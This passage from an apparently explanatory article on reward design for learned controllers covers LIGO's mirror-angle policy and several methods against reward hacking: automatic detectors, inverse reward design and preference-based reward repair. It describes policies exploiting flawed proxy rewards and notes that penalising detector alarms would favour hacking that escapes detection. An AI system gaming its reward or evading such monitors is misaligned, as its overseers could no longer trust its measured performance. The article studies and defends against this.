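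| Control command | 8–20 Hz | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Control command | 20–30 Hz | 0.01 | 1 |
| Control command | 30–130 Hz | 0.5 | 100 |

The table leaves out the jitter because the angle sensor cannot detect it beneath the sensor's noise. The command is a good substitute, since the controller's commands cause most of the mirrors' tilting in the observation band. The command weakens steeply with frequency, so two filters cover this band, with looser levels for the lower part than for the upper part. The commands that steady the mirrors below 3 Hz are far stronger than those in the observation band. The team wanted the filters to suppress these stronger commands by at least 120 decibels, a factor of a million, so that the reward would not penalise the policy for steadying the mirrors.

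The last row is a repair to the reward. Policies trained without it met the other requirements extremely well but sometimes put extra energy into higher frequencies, which the reward did not score. Checking only the scored frequencies would have missed this problem. It is unsurprising from control theory, because a feedback controller cannot suppress noise at every frequency at once. Buchli and colleagues added a lenient penalty, which the article describes as acting above 40 Hz, although the filter settings in the supplement start at 30 Hz.

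### Tests before deployment

Training took place in a simulator fitted to the detector, with domain randomisation. The team chose a policy by its simulated reward, with random exploration switched off, and then tested it under conditions that went beyond training:

| Condition | In training | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of ground motion | 1 to 5 times a baseline | 1 to 10 times |
| Frequency of the unstable motion | Within 20% | Within 20%, with other resonances also shifted |
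| Sudden steps and impulses | None | Up to 100 counts |
| Short oscillating glitches | None | 3–30 Hz, up to 100 counts |
| Extra delay | None | Up to 50 control steps, or 0.2 seconds |

They examined the reward, the control noise and the frequency spectra of both signals. Traditional methods for robust linear control include mathematical predictions of how much disturbance a controller can withstand. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, so simulated tests are needed instead. The supplement lists the conditions but gives no pass marks. A team that copies the procedure should write down its own pass marks before testing, because it is tempting to excuse a borderline result from a policy that was hard to train.

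Buchli and colleagues first tried the method on a small optical cavity at Caltech's 40-metre prototype, where a failure does little harm. At Livingston, a disturbance that knocks the mirrors out of resonance with the laser can interrupt observations for 30 to 90 minutes.

### Results on the detector

The team ran two generations of policy at Livingston and compared each with the conventional controller just before:

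| Test | Controller | Control noise, 10–30 Hz (counts) | Angle error (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Conventional | 0.68 | 11.3 |
| August 2024 | Learned | 0.16 | 33.5 |
| December 2024 | Conventional | 0.79 | 11.3 |
| December 2024 | Learned | 0.025 | 33 |

The December policy cut the noise by a factor of about 32, and by up to 100 in parts of the band. Its angle error of 33 counts, or about 83 nanoradians, was three times the conventional controller's but only a third of the permitted error. The bracketed term in the formula for $\Delta L$ grows by 20%, from about 278 to 333 nanoradians, while the jitter falls 32-fold, so the unwanted change in length shrinks by a factor of about 26. The specification was needed to judge whether the larger angle error mattered.

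The team changed both the network and the reward between the two tests. The August reward scored the unfiltered angle error, which includes sensor noise, and its good and bad levels were ten times stricter than the later reward's. Relaxing a requirement that the physicists did not need may have allowed the policy to reduce its noise, but the new network may also explain the improvement.

The noise figures describe the command, which the reward also scored. Buchli and colleagues calculated the effect on the detector's output from those figures and do not report a direct gain in its sensitivity. The learned policies also ran on the detector only briefly, for well over an hour in April and August 2024 and more than ten minutes in December. Even a controller that runs for two hours without failing could have a true failure rate of up to 1.5 per hour, at 95% confidence, so tests of this length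 provide little evidence about rare events such as strong distant earthquakes.

The learned controller did worse than the conventional one on one held-out measure, because its noise above about 5 Hz was less steady over time. Searches for gravitational waves compare the data with predicted signals and work best when the background noise is steady and Gaussian. Bursts of noise cause false alarms, which force physicists to ignore fainter signals. The bursts are weak at present, and the drop in average noise more than makes up for them. Buchli and colleagues warn that the bursts could start to matter as the rest of the detector improves.

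The team also designed linear controllers by convex optimisation, a numerical method that finds the best solution within given constraints. In simulation these performed about as well as the learned policy, although the policy beat those with the same length of input history. Buchli and colleagues judged the linear controllers unfit for the observatory because they were open-loop unstable, meaning they behave well only while the feedback loop stays closed. One also reacted violently to a short simulated glitch close to the frequency of the mirrors' unstable motion. The learned policy reacted mildly, partly because its output layer caps every command at 2,700 counts. The optimisation had constrained average effort and stability margins but not the response to glitches, so adding that constraint might have produced a usable linear controller.

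### Automated detection

The LIGO team inspected spectra by eye, which is impractical for thousands of training episodes. Shihab and colleagues built six automatic detectors for reward hacking and tested them on 15 simulated environments, mostly games, robot simulations and grids. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them.

Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true one. One raises an alarm when the ratio of the two rewards departs from its usual value, and the other when their correlation drops by more than 0.5 from its level early in training. The other four detect odd reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, extreme scores and tampering with the reward calculation. Together, all six had a precision of 78.4% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of hacked episodes they caught). At the same rate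 of hacking, a thousand episodes would produce 174 correct alarms, 48 false alarms and 39 missed cases.

The number of false alarms depends mostly on how many honest episodes there are. If 2% of a laboratory's episodes involved hacking, the same detectors would raise about 16 correct alarms and 60 false ones per thousand episodes, so about four in five alarms would be false. A stricter threshold raises precision to 85–90% but lowers recall to 65–70%.

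A more basic limit is that two of the detectors need the true objective. Removing either of them reduced overall accuracy the most, while removing any one of the others made little difference. In a laboratory, held-out measures would have to replace the true reward, and these detectors would miss any harm that those measures don't capture. The detectors for unusual actions and extreme scores would also flag good new strategies, since a result such as a 32-fold drop in noise looks suspicious.

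The error rates warrant some caution because Shihab and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same labelled set, though with cross-validation, and three of the environments were built to provoke hacking. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds make 750 runs, so the study's 15,247 episodes average about 20 per run. Yet hacking reportedly emerged between episodes 200 and 800, which is possible only if the team recorded a small sample of each run. Detection took 9 to 15 episodes on average, a delay that is harmless in a simulator but could be expensive on a real machine.

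A team can also stress-test the evaluation without knowing the true reward. It recalculates the return of a recorded run after a change that should not matter, such as using a second set of sensors, shifting the averaging window or extending the run. If the return changes a lot, the policy may be exploiting a quirk of the calculation. The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals instead of oscillating would have failed this test if somebody had lengthened its two-millisecond window.

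### Treating the reward as evidence

When a test exposes a flaw, the usual repair is to add a term to the reward and retrain the controller, as the LIGO team did. That works if somebody can identify what is missing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for flaws that nobody has identified. The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designers want, interpreted in light of the situations they had in mind when they wrote it.

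The method describes each run by a list of features $\phi$, such as distance travelled or time spent on grass, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment $\tilde M$. The designers are then more likely to write a reward if its behaviour there is good by their own standards:

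$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto e^{\,\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how competent the designers are. Bayes' rule gives a probability for every possible set of true weights. A cautious planner can then avoid actions that would be bad under any plausible weights, or ask for help.

In the main example, a designer wants a robot on a grid to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and trains it on a map without lava. Penalising lava would have made no difference on that map, so the written reward carries no information about lava, and the robot remains uncertain about it. On a new map, a robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava, while the cautious planner goes round it. In a variation, two sensors both identify the target during training but later disagree about some squares. The planner heads for a square on which they agree, and a similar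 choice would be sensible with two magnetic probes after one has drifted.

The inference is much less useful when the designers overlooked a drawback that was already present in training. Suppose that using a certain coil gains 1 unit of performance but does 2 units of damage if the coil is fragile. The designers can choose between a reward that leads the policy to use the coil and one that leads it to avoid the coil. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a 73% chance that they choose the first reward if the coil is sturdy and a 27% chance if it is fragile. If they choose it, the inferred probability that the coil is fragile falls from a prior of 50% to 27%, or to 5% with $\beta = 3$. On TCV, the policy could use the coils that later came under strain in the simulator, and the designers did not know about the problem. Under inverse reward design, the lack of a penalty would have counted as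 evidence that using those coils was acceptable.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. Normalising the probabilities requires working out the behaviour that each reward the designers could have written would produce. For a TCV-sized controller, each of these rewards would take one to three days of training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid part of this work by sampling a limited set of rewards, or by treating the behaviour $\tilde\phi$ as if it came from $\beta$ expert demonstrations and applying existing methods for learning rewards from demonstrations.

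Two follow-up papers describe ways to get more evidence from the designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets them write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these into one that fits all of them. A tokamak team could do this for each type of plasma. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take a more general form than a weighted sum, as long as Bayesian inference over it remains feasible. Neither approach reveals a harmful effect the designers do not know about.

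### Learning a correction from comparisons

People who cannot write down what is wrong with a controller can often say which of two runs they prefer. Preference-based reward repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, uses such comparisons to learn a correction $g$ to the written reward:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction starts at zero. Each round then has four steps:

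1. Train a policy on the current reward $\hat r$.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair, with one run from each policy.
4. Fit the correction to all comparisons so far, and start again.

Many corrections can explain the same comparisons, so the fitting step has to choose among them. The method sorts the pairs by whether the original reward ranked them as people did, and minimises

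$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\bigl[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\bigr]$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction along run $\tau$. The first term is small when the repaired reward predicts the comparisons well. The second discourages changes where the original reward was right. The third discourages raising the reward of the better run, which leaves lowering the reward of the worse one. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as agreeing pairs accumulate.

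In the beam example, physicists prefer a run that delivers the beam immediately to one that polishes it forever, but the proxy gives the second run a higher reward. The third term keeps the reward for delivery fixed, so the correction has to lower the reward for polishing, which is the only change the proxy needs.

Without the two extra terms, the method can raise the reward for whatever the reference policy did. In the tomato-watering gridworld, this produced a policy that visited the same few tomatoes as the reference policy and did not look for others. Lowering the reward for bad behaviour instead keeps untried options attractive.

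Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. One bounds regret, the true return lost compared with the best policy, summed over $T$ rounds. Regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee holds only if the true return is a weighted sum of known features. It also applies to a variant of the method that deliberately explores uncertain policies, and the team did not use that variant in its main experiments.

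The other guarantee, which covers the version they did use, is that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference's. The proof assumes that the comparisons are error-free, reflect how far each run falls short of the best possible decisions, and cover every run that either policy could produce. The policy is not guaranteed to stop changing. It may also settle on a mediocre solution, because once it beats the reference, the comparisons agree with the existing reward and lead to no further corrections.

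The experiments used four familiar simulated tasks with flawed rewards:

| Task | Runs per policy in each round | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 19 | 361 |
| Traffic | 19 | 361 |
| Blood glucose | 39 | 1,521 |
| Epidemic | 79 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, repair was well ahead of every alternative in three of the four tasks, but in traffic it only matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, in all four tasks, it equalled or beat every alternative and its policies outperformed the reference. Replacing the reference with a randomly initialised policy made little difference, so a laboratory without a trusted controller could still use the method. But the second guarantee would then ensure only that the policy is no worse than a random one.

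A computer made all the comparisons, using the true reward. At one minute each, 6,241 comparisons would take a person more than a hundred hours, and 361 would take six. Ranking the runs may be faster, because each round compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. Ranking the 38 traffic runs from best to worst would settle all 361 pairs, if the person's judgements were consistent. Human judgements are less consistent than a computer's. The results on the tomato grid got worse when the team doubled the noise in the labels, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

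The method also needs a reasonable starting reward, and it failed to repair one that was a randomly initialised network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose some of the correction network's settings using a policy trained on the true reward, which a laboratory would not have. In the glucose task, the repaired reward worked well for the amount of training used during the repair, but performance declined when they trained a new policy on it for much longer. The comparisons had corrected the reward only around the behaviour that people had been shown. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest using the same amount of training after the repair as during it.

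For a physical machine, the quality of the comparisons depends on what the judges can see. If the simulator doesn't compute coil strain, a judge who looks only at the plasma's shape won't object to a run that strains the coils, though a coil engineer who sees the currents might reject it at once.

### Held-out measures after many revisions

Adding a measurement to the reward makes it less useful as an independent test of the policy. A clean spectrum above the observation band was independent evidence of a good policy until the LIGO team added its high-frequency penalty, after which it showed only that training had worked. If the team now adds a reward for steady noise, it will need a different test, such as counting false alarms in a simulated search for gravitational waves.

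A measure can become less reliable even if it never enters the reward, because designers keep the revisions that improve it. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law again. If 20 revisions are equally good and the noise is normally distributed, the best reading will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average. Pass-or-fail tests have the same problem. If each bad controller has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

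Fresh runs solve the problem of lucky readings, since a policy that passed by chance will probably fail the next time. They do not help when the measure itself is incomplete. If a team revises its reward until the average lift looks right, every new run will show the same good average, however much the lift swings around it. Similarly, if a team penalised every episode that triggered an automatic detector, training would favour policies that hack the reward without triggering it, and fresh runs would not expose them.

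The more closely a measure follows the true objective, the more slowly it degrades. A measure that nearly equals the objective, such as the rate at which a search recovers artificial signals added to the data, can stay useful through many revisions because improving it is what the scientists want. An indirect measure such as actuator saturation becomes unreliable sooner, since a designer can eliminate saturation by capping the command at 95% of its range without changing the controller's strategy.

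None of these studies measured this loss of value directly, so there is no tested rule for how many revisions are safe. A reasonable precaution is to divide the measures into two groups in advance. The designers consult one group as often as they like, while a colleague who does not work on the reward keeps the other and applies it only to the final candidate. If that candidate fails and the designers learn why, the measure it failed is no longer an independent test, and the next candidate needs a new one. The designers should also record the number of revisions, because a controller that passed on the second attempt deserves more trust than one that passed on the fortieth.
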